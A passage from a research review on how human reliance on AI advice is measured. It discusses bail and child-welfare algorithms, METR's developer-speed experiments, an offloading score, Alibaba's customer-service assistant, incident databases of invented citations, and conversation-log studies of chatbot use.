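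Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, offer a way to judge whether a laboratory result is likely to carry over to the workplace. They draw a causal diagram of a task, with arrows showing which parts affect the others. The diagram contains the facts the algorithm uses, the facts only the person knows, the decision, the outcome the person cares about and the recorded outcome that stands in for it.

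The most important arrow runs from the decision to the outcome. If it is absent, the right answer is the same whatever the person decides, and the main risk is that the record is a poor proxy for it. If it is present, four more problems can arise:

- The decision may change the outcome, as when an investigation prevents harm.
- The record contains the outcome only for the option that somebody chose.
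- Earlier officials may have treated some groups differently, so the data represent those groups poorly.
- Something that only the official knew may have affected both the decision and the outcome.

The diagram can be reduced to three questions, which show how the tasks in laboratories and workplaces differ:

| Task | Can the decision change the outcome? | Does the person know things the algorithm doesn't? | Does the recorded outcome capture what matters? |
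|---|---|---|---|
| Counting jellybeans in a picture | No | Hardly | Yes |
| Predicting re-arrest in a laboratory | No | Usually not | Yes, for someone paid to predict re-arrest |
| Reading a mammogram | Not whether cancer is present now | Sometimes | Mostly |
| Deciding bail | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Screening calls about child abuse | Yes | Yes | Partly |

In laboratory studies of bail decisions, participants usually see a short description with much the same facts as the algorithm uses. They can override the algorithm only because they interpret those facts differently, whereas a judge may have noticed something in the courtroom. These experiments can test whether people weigh an algorithm's prediction sensibly against their own, but not whether officials know when their additional information should prevail. Whether an override is good or bad depends in large part on that judgment.

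Most experiments share this limitation. Guerdan and colleagues examined 72 studies of people making decisions with predictive algorithms. In 66 of them, researchers treated the recorded answer as the true one, the person and the algorithm had the same information, and the decision had no effect on the outcome. None of the 72 varied whether decisions changed outcomes. A better experiment on bail would give participants facts the algorithm lacks, make only some of those facts useful, and reward participants for aims beyond predicting re-arrest.

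### Aims that the score leaves out

Officials can object that researchers are judging them on the wrong task. Stapleton and colleagues say that judging call workers by the tool's own target is like scoring a player at a game they are "not actually playing". The tool predicts events over the next two years, but workers also consider whether a child is in danger now and what an investigation could achieve. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the same research, describes a worker who saw no reason to count a prison term from ten years earlier, because it had "nothing to do with what's going on today". De-Arteaga and colleagues add that a worker can trust a score and still have good reason not to follow it.

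The trial by Grimon and Mills is the best evidence for this view. At another American child-protection agency, they randomly chose the reported families for whom workers could consult a risk score. Teams of about five workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. They looked at the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in the group with scores, although the agency investigated about the same number of families in both groups.

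The hospital records include outcomes even for children in families that workers chose not to investigate. They also come from outside the agency, unlike records of removal from home.

Workers with the score did not investigate more of the high-scoring children. On a measure of agreement, they could therefore have appeared to ignore the tool, even though it helped them. Grimon and Mills found from notes of the discussions that the score seemed to direct attention to information it did not include, such as recent changes in the family. They suggest that workers considered not only how much danger a child was in but also how much an investigation would help, which may be little if the agency already knows a high-risk family well. They estimate that requiring workers to follow the score would have produced worse results, though they could not test this directly because the agency could not legally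 let the algorithm decide alone.

This defence is weaker for bail. In the court that Kleinberg and colleagues studied, judges could by law consider only the risk that a defendant would flee or be arrested again, so an override that increased those risks was harder to justify. In sentencing, judges must also consider how serious the crime was and what punishment it deserves. In Virginia, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice in ways that favoured younger defendants and led to longer sentences for Black defendants. Judges' wider aims may justify mercy for the young, but they do not justify longer sentences based on race.

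Researchers can partly test whether overrides draw on real knowledge. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on five advisers at Georgia State University, who supported students using an algorithm that flagged those at risk. The researchers compared students who looked alike in the data available to an algorithm. For several kinds of help, which made up about two-thirds of all the help given, the advisers' choices were still related to how the students later did. This suggests that the advisers had noticed something the data did not contain. Schechtman and colleagues stress that passing the test does not prove expertise, because the help itself may have changed the results.

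A child-protection agency could apply the test to reports with the same score and similar recorded histories, using hospital records as the outcome. It would count only injuries in the days between the call and the visit, so that the investigation itself could not affect the comparison. If the children whom workers chose to investigate were injured more often in that period than those they passed over, the workers probably had information that was missing from the score. Such injuries are rare, so the agency would need many thousands of reports.

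## Software, customer service and freelance work

A child-abuse hotline worker sees one score for each report, so researchers can check whether the worker's decision matched it. A programmer working with a chatbot may get dozens of replies in an afternoon, paste in parts of some, rewrite others and ignore the rest. Much office work also has no single suggestion to accept or reject, so researchers have to count other things. Some of these counts resemble the measures that Ibrahim and colleagues proposed for language models.

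### What researchers can count

One option is to count how much AI-written text or code remains after editing. This misses cases where a person rewrites an AI's plan in their own words but may still keep its mistake. The total amount of code is also a poor guide to how much work got done. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, point out that AI can lead developers to write longer code that does the same job, or to split one piece of work into several. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that developers with AI write much more code but don't release as much new software.

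Researchers can also count the subtasks that people hand over to an AI. This shows how the person and the AI divide the work, but not whether the AI did its part well. A simple count also gives page layout the same weight as database design.

A third option is to count checks, such as tests run or changes reviewed. A check can catch an error, but a hurried reviewer may miss it, and a test may not cover the faulty code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of software work at 718 firms, which had adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of updates needed revision. Developers may have submitted more faulty code, but reviewers may also have become stricter or faced larger updates.

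Of these measures, the number of faults found later is the closest to over-reliance, because it includes errors that everyone missed at first. But the count leaves out faults that remain hidden, and a fault may take months to appear. Researchers also need to know whether the AI or a person introduced each fault, and how many faults the same people would have produced without AI.

Questionnaires are easier to collect but can miss over-reliance. Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026), in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, followed 43 software engineering students through a semester-long team project. Some students had let AI make so many decisions that they could no longer understand their own program, which made them depend on AI even more. The researchers learned of this from students' written comments and group discussions, but could not detect it from the fixed-choice survey questions.

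### The offloading score

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, propose a measure based on how much work an AI tool saves. They calculate it in three stages:

1. Software records a person's keystrokes, clicks and screenshots, and language models turn the recording into a list of steps, such as "edit the page layout".
2. A language model picks out the steps that involved AI and estimates the steps an average person would have taken to reach the same result without it.
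3. The researchers compare the two lists.

*offloading score = (steps without AI − steps observed) ÷ steps without AI*

Suppose a programmer takes 100 steps, 15 of them with AI, and the model estimates that those 15 would have taken 75 steps without it. The whole job would have taken 85 + 75 = 160 steps without AI, 60 more than it did, so the score is 60/160, or 0.375. If every step counts equally, the programmer has offloaded about 38% of the work.

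To test the score, Padmakumar and colleagues hired 40 freelance programmers to build small web applications, such as a recipe finder, with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools under time pressure, so a good measure should score the one-hour group higher.

| Measure | One hour | Four hours | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
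| Offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 | 0.018 |
| Share of steps that involved AI | 16.4% | 9.7% | 0.03 |
| Share of code attributed to AI | 15.2% | 5.2% | 0.072 |
| Self-reported mental load | 3.63 | 3.56 | 0.881 |

The paper gives the difference in offloading scores as 43%, although the two averages in the table imply 46%. The groups did not differ significantly in self-reported mental load or in the other usage measures that the researchers compared with the score, including the number of AI interactions and the share of time spent using AI.

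This evidence against the older measures is weaker than it looks. The share of code attributed to AI was almost three times as high in the one-hour group, and a study with more than 20 people per group might well have found that difference significant. The share of steps that involved AI did differ significantly between the groups, and measuring it doesn't require anyone to imagine how the work would have gone without AI. The self-report in this comparison asked how mentally demanding the task was, not how much people relied on AI.

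The result also has more than one interpretation. The two groups took almost the same number of AI-assisted steps (an average of 17 with one hour and 18 with four), but the four-hour group took more steps without AI (157 compared with 132). A person who used AI in the same way but then spent longer testing the program would get a lower score, which could reflect better checking or just extra polishing.

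The results depend heavily on the estimated steps. Padmakumar and colleagues asked 20 participants to rate some of the estimates for their own work, and the participants judged about 85% of those at least plausible. But the estimates describe an average person, so they may not suit an expert who could have done the job in fewer steps or a beginner who could not have done it at all.

### Deciding whether the reliance was appropriate

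The offloading score does not measure the quality of the AI's work, so a high score alone does not show over-reliance. Padmakumar and colleagues therefore pair it with an outcome that matters to the user or employer. They chose how well participants understood the program they had just built, since someone may later have to repair it. Participants answered ten questions about how the program worked, and a language model graded the answers against the code. The researchers set the minimum acceptable average at 0.33, equivalent to "partially correct".

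Among all participants, those who offloaded more tended to understand their programs only slightly less well (a correlation of −0.145). The correlation was −0.44 without a cluster of about 30% of participants, who had offloaded a lot and still understood their programs well. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest using the pattern among the remaining participants to set a threshold above which reliance is likely to leave people with too little understanding.

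Such a threshold would need testing on new people, because removing the participants who combine high reliance with good understanding is bound to make the link between reliance and poor understanding look stronger. An employer also couldn't know in advance which staff belonged to that cluster.

The survey answers give some idea of what set the groups apart. Five people in the high-understanding cluster had used AI for features they did not know how to build, and one described planning back and forth with it. In the group with high reliance and poor understanding, four of the seven who answered already knew how to do the task but used AI for speed or out of habit. Some people in that group had not realised their programs contained certain features. Two people with low scores said in interviews they would have used AI more if they had known what it could do, which suggests under-reliance.

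An employer who paired the score with a different outcome, such as faults found within six months, might judge the same person differently, because a programmer can understand a program thoroughly and still have accepted a faulty line in it.

### What developers believed about their own speed

People can also misjudge how much a tool helps them. Becker and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied this between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the leading models.

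Before the tasks, the developers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%. The measured time was 19% longer with AI, so their later estimate was off by 39 percentage points.

The developers had recorded the time for each task themselves, and their overall impression did not match those records. But nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so developers who finished a task with AI could only guess how long it would have taken without it. Outside experts did no better, with economists predicting a 39% time saving and machine-learning specialists 38%.

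Earlier experiments with set tasks had found that AI saved time. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reported a trial with 96 Google engineers in which AI cut the time spent on a complex task by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. Paradis and colleagues warned that their laboratory result might not apply more broadly. But the difference between the Google and METR results can't be attributed to the laboratory setting alone, because the developers, tools and tasks also differed. METR's developers knew their projects very well, so AI had less to add.

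### METR's later results

The 19% slowdown describes tools from early 2025, and METR's later work suggests that it no longer holds.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | With and without AI | 19% more time with AI |
| From August 2025, returning developers | With and without AI | 18% less time (between 38% less and 9% more) |
| From August 2025, new developers | With and without AI | 4% less time (between 15% less and 9% more) |
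| Survey, published May 2026 | People's own estimates | Typically three times as fast with AI |
| Pilot, published November 2026 | A newer and an older model | 1.8 times as fast with the newer model |

METR (2026) estimated the two results from the second experiment but thinks the true saving was probably larger. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why the data are unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and AI probably helped these people a lot. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, so the time spent on each task was hard to define. METR (2026) adds in a progress report that developers held back work because they expected AI to speed it up.

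A reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, fits this explanation. It estimated a time saving of 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. If developers withheld the tasks on which AI would have helped most, the average saving would be too low. The difference also suggests that the developers had some idea of where AI would help, even if they misjudged by how much.

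METR (2026) surveyed people about how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. They typically estimated that AI had tripled their speed and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of these figures. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 result. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in the first experiment were taking longer with AI. The survey and the experiment involved different people and questions, so this comparison does not prove that the respondents were wrong.

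The November pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave everyone eight hours to make the same program run faster and randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. The pilot deliberately had no group without AI, so it shows how much better the newer model was for this task, but not how much either model helped compared with working without AI.

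So the 2025 slowdown is out of date as an estimate of how AI affects developers' speed. It is unclear whether developers still misjudge that effect. They could now be right that AI saves them time and still be wrong about how much. Finding out would require an experiment that asks developers for their estimates and also measures the true effect, and such experiments are becoming harder to run as fewer people agree to work without AI.

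### Why a misjudged benefit is not an accepted error

Misjudging a tool's benefit and accepting its errors are separate mistakes, and a person can make one without the other. One developer may reject every faulty suggestion but spend so long reading them that the work takes longer, and still believe that AI saved time. Another may accept wrong advice by pasting in faulty code, yet finish early and correctly report having saved time.

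The 2025 study probably had more people like the first developer. The projects had strict standards, and the code they finally accepted rarely contained mistakes, so some of the extra time may have gone into finding and fixing the AI's errors. The 39-point gap is therefore not a rate of over-reliance in the narrow sense of accepting wrong advice. Repeatedly choosing a tool that slows the work down might count as over-reliance under Ibrahim and colleagues' broader definition, which includes unsuitable delegation.

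The two mistakes could be linked. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who divides limited effort between projects. A worker who overestimates the AI puts too little effort into each project. Over some range, a more capable AI then makes the combined results worse, because the worker withdraws more effort than the improvement justifies. This is a theoretical result, and METR's experiments did not test whether the developers who most overestimated AI also checked its code least.

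### Customer service at Alibaba

Reliance on AI is easier to measure in customer service because an AI can draft a specific message and the software can log what happens to it. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,940 customer service agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, all with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, the company gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of them, chosen at random. At the start of a chat, the assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it.

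Alibaba's software recorded whether the agent sent a suggestion unchanged with one click, copied and edited one, or used none. Agents sent an unchanged suggestion in 17.1% of chats and only edited suggestions in another 4.4%. About 18% of the agents with access never used the assistant, and 6% used it in every chat.

On average, access to the assistant helped agents identify problems 7.9% faster and raised customer ratings by 0.04 on a five-point scale. It did not change how often customers came back within three days with the same problem, which happened after 38% of chats, so agents were not solving more problems. The company's rules about what agents could offer had not changed.

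Ni and colleagues then divided the agents into five groups by their average rating in the four weeks before the experiment:

| Earlier ratings | Chats in which agents used a suggestion | Effect of access on rating | Effect on customers returning within three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39% | +0.81 | None |
| Second | 25% | +0.19 | Not significant |
| Third | 22% | +0.08 | Not significant |
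| Fourth | 18% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Highest fifth | 18% | −0.28 | +0.9 percentage points |

Part of this pattern may be regression to the mean. Agents had fewer than 40 ratings each on average in those four weeks, so some fell into the lowest group through bad luck and would have improved anyway, and some in the highest group would have slipped. Comparing agents with and without AI inside each group would remove this effect, but the published model appears to adjust only for daily trends that all the groups shared. The estimates also imply that using the assistant in every chat would raise the lowest group's average rating from 2.2 to 4.3, above the highest group's earlier average of 4.0, which seems implausible.

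### Effects after the AI-assisted stage

The assistant worked mainly in the opening stage of a chat, but its effects continued afterward. Ni and colleagues estimated that agents who went from never using the assistant to using it in every chat would reply about 10% faster in the opening stage and 8% faster in the closing stage, when they confirm that the problem is solved. Their customers would write shorter messages and send fewer pictures.

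For the agents with the highest earlier ratings, the later stages went worse. Their replies would be 17% slower while carrying out the solution and 19% slower in the closing stage. They would also spend longer in other customers' chats before coming back, and the share of customers who returned within ten minutes would rise by 3.5 percentage points. Ni and colleagues suggest a likely but unproven explanation: the assistant disrupted these agents' way of working by making them more likely to turn to another chat. Looking only at which suggestions agents accepted would miss this kind of harm, because it could occur even if every suggestion was right.

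The study also comes close to measuring accepted errors. At the end of each chat, agents recorded the type of problem, such as a refund or a repair. The researchers compared this with the type implied by the AI's suggestion. In the lowest-rated group, agents used 40.4% of the suggestions that matched and 37.0% of those that didn't. In the highest-rated group, they used 19.7% and 15.5%.

Ni and colleagues conclude that agents used the suggestions selectively and that over-reliance does not explain the decline among the best agents. The conclusion about over-reliance is reasonable, because those agents used the assistant less than most others. But the gaps of three to four percentage points show very little selectivity. If a mismatch always meant a wrong suggestion, the lowest-rated agents would have been almost as likely to use wrong advice as right.

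A mismatch is only a rough sign of error. The researchers inferred the AI's diagnosis from keywords and counted many vague suggestions, such as "How may I help you?", as mismatches. An agent who accepted a wrong diagnosis might also have recorded it as the final one, so the error would count as a match. A reviewer who had not seen the AI's suggestions would need to read a sample of chats to determine which suggestions were wrong.

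Alibaba also surveyed 834 agents five months later. Two-thirds said they tended to follow the assistant at busy times, but in the experiment agents had used it slightly less often when handling more chats at once. The two findings are not fully comparable, because agents had more experience by the time of the survey and a busy period is not quite the same as having many chats open. Even so, the mismatch is a reason to use logs rather than recollection when measuring how workload affects reliance.

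### When an evaluator can see the reliance

Employees may also rely on AI more or less depending on who is watching. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, to sort images into categories. The job followed the two-step design, with an AI recommendation as the advice. Each freelancer earned $10, and a personnel specialist's ratings would determine which 30% were offered the job again for $20.

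Almog randomly varied whether the specialist would see only a freelancer's share of correct final answers, or also how often the freelancer had changed an answer after seeing the AI's recommendation. The freelancers all knew which applied to them, and that the specialist was supposed to judge only how accurate they would be if they did the same job again with AI.

| What the specialist could see | Switched to the AI's answer | Final answers correct |
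|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 30.5% | 79.1% |
| Accuracy and reliance on AI | 26.2% | 76.4% |

Freelancers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but these were no more accurate. They were also no better at choosing when to switch. For every 100 images, they switched about four fewer times and got almost three fewer answers right, so most of the advice they turned down must have been correct. Visibility increased their under-reliance and lowered the score that would decide whether they got more work.

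Almog also tried to reassure a third group by letting them know that the specialist had heard about their strong record on the platform, but they held back from using AI just as the second group did. When freelancers could choose which quality their public feedback would highlight, those whose feedback would also mention their AI use were more than twice as likely to choose confidence in their own judgment. They seem to have feared that following an AI's advice would make them look unsure of themselves.

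The fear had some basis. Almog later asked returning freelancers to rate one another and paid them according to how accurate their eventual partner was. They still rated people lower for using AI. Three extra switches to the AI's answer lowered a person's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did.

### What this means for anonymous experiments

In most laboratory studies of AI advice, nobody whose opinion matters to participants sees how often they follow it. If employees follow AI less when a manager can see them doing so, anonymous experiments will overstate how often people follow it at work, and could therefore overestimate over-reliance and underestimate under-reliance. Being observed might partly explain why judges and clinicians often ignore good advice, although neither group's behaviour has been traced to it.

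Making reliance visible reduced switching by about four percentage points, which is small compared with the differences between many of the experiments on AI advice. The effect may be larger in an ordinary job, where a manager's criteria are less clear and a reputation lasts longer than a 30-minute task. Almog's comparison leaves out part of the difference between a laboratory and a job, because even the freelancers whose reliance was private knew that someone would judge their accuracy.

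Almog notes that concern about appearances could in principle make people rely on AI either more or less. Some employers expect staff to use AI, and an employee who wants to look up to date might accept advice that they would have questioned in private. The right adjustment to laboratory rates of reliance depends on what a particular employer values, so subtracting four points from every rate would not correct them.

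Visibility may also affect some people more than others. If the people who rely most on AI in private are also the most anxious to hide it, an anonymous test could rank employees in the wrong order even if it measured average reliance correctly. Researchers could check this by testing the same people twice, once anonymously and once with their reliance visible to their own manager, using different questions of equal difficulty. They would need to vary which test came first and include enough wrong advice to see whether being watched makes people better at rejecting wrong advice or just more likely to reject any advice.

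## Tracking reliance over time

METR's finding that AI slowed experienced developers down was out of date within about a year. Rates of over-reliance could go out of date as quickly, because both the models and their users' habits keep changing. Several records already span years, but a rise or fall in them is hard to interpret.

### Why a count of incidents can mislead

An accepted error enters a public record only if someone notices it and reports it:

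*recorded incidents = uses × AI error rate × acceptance given error × chance of being noticed and reported*

Suppose an AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, while the share of wrong answers that users accept rises from 30% to 60% because they have stopped expecting mistakes. Over the same period, use triples and accepted errors become twice as likely to be discovered.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
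|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| AI error rate | 10% | 2% |
| Acceptance given error | 30% | 60% |
| Accepted errors per 100 uses | 3 | 1.2 |
| Accepted errors in total | 3,000 | 3,600 |
| Chance of being noticed and reported | 1% | 2% |
| Recorded incidents | 30 | 72 |

Recorded incidents more than double, although each use is 60% less likely to end in an accepted error. The record would look the same if use had grown 2.4 times and neither the AI nor its users had changed. People now accept wrong answers twice as often, but working that out from the number of incidents requires an estimate of every other term.

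### Incident databases

Ibrahim and colleagues looked for a trend in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. They gave three language models the titles and descriptions of 1,339 incidents from 2015 to 2025, and counted an incident as over-reliance only if all three models labelled it that way. Of these, 147 incidents, or 11%, met this standard. The yearly number of over-reliance incidents grew as AI spread, and they made up a sustained share of all incidents.

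That share depends on how many other reports there are, so it does not measure over-reliance per use. A wave of reports about deepfake scams, which did not count as over-reliance under the models' instructions, would lower the share even if people relied on AI exactly as before. The instructions also included harm from a lack of human supervision, which is broader than accepting wrong advice.

The labels are also rough. One of the researchers coded 100 incidents without seeing the models' labels and agreed with the models on 78. Judging from the published scores, this researcher saw over-reliance in 11 of the 63 incidents the models had labelled negative. If the same proportion held across the database, the models would have missed about 200 cases, more than they found. (The description of this check mentions 50 incidents with a positive label, but the scores are based on 37.) Ibrahim and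 colleagues consider the labels good enough to describe a trend, but not to test for a change at a particular date.

A narrower database avoids some of these problems. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, collects court decisions about material that an AI invented, typically citations of cases that do not exist. People who file such citations have usually accepted an AI's error when something was at stake. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put it at 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

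The quarterly numbers for 2026 have fallen, however, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 in roughly the first eight weeks of the fourth quarter. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, which would mean that the AI error rate has dropped. This is plausible, but the recent quarters are probably incomplete. If the quarterly numbers go by the date of the decision, subtracting them from the total leaves 944 decisions from before 2026, which is 232 more than the database held at the end of December. Late additions on that scale could erase the fall from 462 to 376.

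The database also depends heavily on what judges notice. Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, writes that AI's legal mistakes range from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client. A judge is much less likely to remark on a weak argument than on a fake case. If better models make fewer blatant errors but still make subtle ones, the count will fall faster than the number of AI errors people accept. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, so the count is also a poor guide to lawyers' habits.

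A survey of all citations would supply the missing denominator. Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park attempted one with millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025, as described in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). They found no spike in invalid citations. About 6% were defective across all years, including those before generative AI became common. This is compatible with Charlotin's count, because a few thousand invented cases would be too few to notice among the many errors people were already making in millions of filings.

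### Invented references in science

Scientific papers have a cleaner baseline. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers against bibliographic databases. Until late 2022, the share of references with no match was small and fairly stable, and the mismatches were mostly due to formatting errors and obscure sources. The researchers treated any excess over that baseline as references invented by AI.

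| Collection | Invented references, August 2025 |
|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints, mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% |
| SSRN (working papers, mainly social science and law) | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central (journal articles) | 0.27% |

The rise was steepest from the middle of 2024. Meanwhile, some models had become much better at citing real sources. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions a study by Walters and Wilder in which 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 were invented, compared with 18% of those from GPT-4. If authors moved to better models, they must have asked for many more references, checked them less, or both. The series doesn't show which, because nobody knows how many references authors obtained from an AI.

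Papers with a few unmatched references became much more common, while papers in which at least half the references were unmatched increased far more slowly. This pattern is consistent with many authors accepting some of an AI's suggestions without checking them, rather than a few letting it make up whole bibliographies.

Zhao and colleagues also estimated how often existing checks catch invented references. About 79% of the invented references got past arXiv's moderators, who do not systematically audit reference lists. When the researchers traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85% of the invented references were still there. Few other records of accepted errors include an estimate of how many go unnoticed.

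### Conversation logs

Companies that run chatbots can study how people respond to advice without waiting for someone to report harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations from about a week in December 2025 with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. Language models did the reading:

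1. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each of the three risks in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four related factors, including dependence on the AI.
3. Where a risk was moderate or severe, Opus 4.5 looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message that the AI had written.
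4. Opus 4.5 summarised the behaviour, and software grouped similar summaries so that the researchers could describe patterns without reading private conversations.

The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%, and signs of an action at odds with the user's values in 0.018%. The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

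More than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would fail only on the severe conversations. The ratings also combine the AI's behaviour with the user's. A conversation can count as a severe risk because the AI supplied fabricated information, whether or not the user believed it, so the rate does not measure how often users accept the AI's errors.

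Sharma and colleagues classified over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe risk increased, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. New Claude models came out at about that time, although the increase was too gradual for their release to explain all of it. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Or better models may have given people fewer ordinary failures to complain about, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of those rated.

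A change in the mix of tasks can also produce a trend. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that coding was moving out of Claude.ai, the chat service, into more automated workflows. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations in the December sample. If half of those conversations moved elsewhere, the average risk in the rest could rise by up to a quarter without anyone behaving differently. Sharma and colleagues found that risk had also increased within the most affected subjects, so a changing mix does not account for all of their trend.

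Conversations with moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A company that tracked only satisfaction could therefore miss growing over-reliance or even mistake it for an improvement.

A second study, Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), comes closer to measuring whether people check what they accept. Its researchers associate 24 behaviours with using AI well, 11 of which are visible in a conversation. Claude Sonnet 4 judged which of the 11 were present in each of 9,830 conversations from one week. In 85.7% of the conversations, users built on earlier replies instead of accepting the first one and moving on.

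About 12% of the conversations produced something such as a document or code. In these, users gave more detailed instructions but were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts, 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. Polished output may have discouraged scrutiny. But as Anthropic acknowledges, users may have run the code or shown the draft to a colleague, and neither would appear in the log.

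The results were stable across days and languages, but this is only weak evidence that the classifiers are accurate, because a classifier that made the same mistake every day would also give stable results. The index so far provides a single baseline, and Anthropic plans to compare new users with experienced ones.

Neither study could observe what users did after a conversation ended. A user who writes "perfect" may delete the text a minute later, and one who objects to an answer may still act on it. Sharma and colleagues could detect a regretted action only if the user came back to the same conversation and mentioned it. They also examined each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether a person was handing over more decisions from month to month.

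### Following the same people

Experiments can record what people do after they see an AI fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts failed, depending on the participant's group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents each time it succeeded.

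| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of a try at that failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column assumes that the tool would fail as often as it had in the demonstration. On that assumption, its value fell by 20 cents between the first group and the last, while bids fell by only 6 cents. People reacted to errors, but too weakly, and they undervalued the most reliable version the most. But they had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have expected worse results than the examples showed.

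Anthis and colleagues had also predicted that failures on simple diagrams would put people off more than failures on complex ones, but the difference was not significant. Participants didn't learn how their own attempts had gone until the end of the study, so the experiment doesn't show whether reliance recovers after a run of good answers.

Studies that last for weeks have mostly tracked attitudes. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes an experiment in which 89 people used a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, mainly to talk about personal and emotional matters. They became more attached to it but did not report a measurable rise in dependency. The researchers surveyed them again a year later, because five weeks may be too short for dependency to develop.

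*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) has a useful design for studying trends. The researchers randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot held 12 conversations with it over three weeks and reported each week whether they preferred AI to people for personal advice. Comparing them with the group that had no chatbot helps separate the effect of using one from changes in opinion that would have happened anyway.

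*Tailored to you* (2026) measured behaviour by testing whether people accepted an AI's impossible suggestions for new uses of a household item. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first of five daily sessions, 999 completed them all. Because the test came only after the fifth session, it could compare versions of the AI but could not show whether anyone's reliance had grown during the week.

Repeated testing is more informative when people are tested both with and without AI. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people took part in sessions at the start and after two and four weeks. In each session, they judged some news items alone, judged them again after discussing them with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. The discussions reduced belief in false news but built no lasting skill at spotting it. Testing people only with the chatbot could have made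 its help look like learning.

Busy professionals are difficult to keep in a study. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026) asked 28 doctors to rate an AI assistant in a diary on each of five days, and only 10 made an entry every day. Their ratings did not change significantly. If the doctors who found the assistant least helpful were also the first to stop making entries, the average could look stable while opinion among all 28 was getting worse.

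### Performance when the AI is absent

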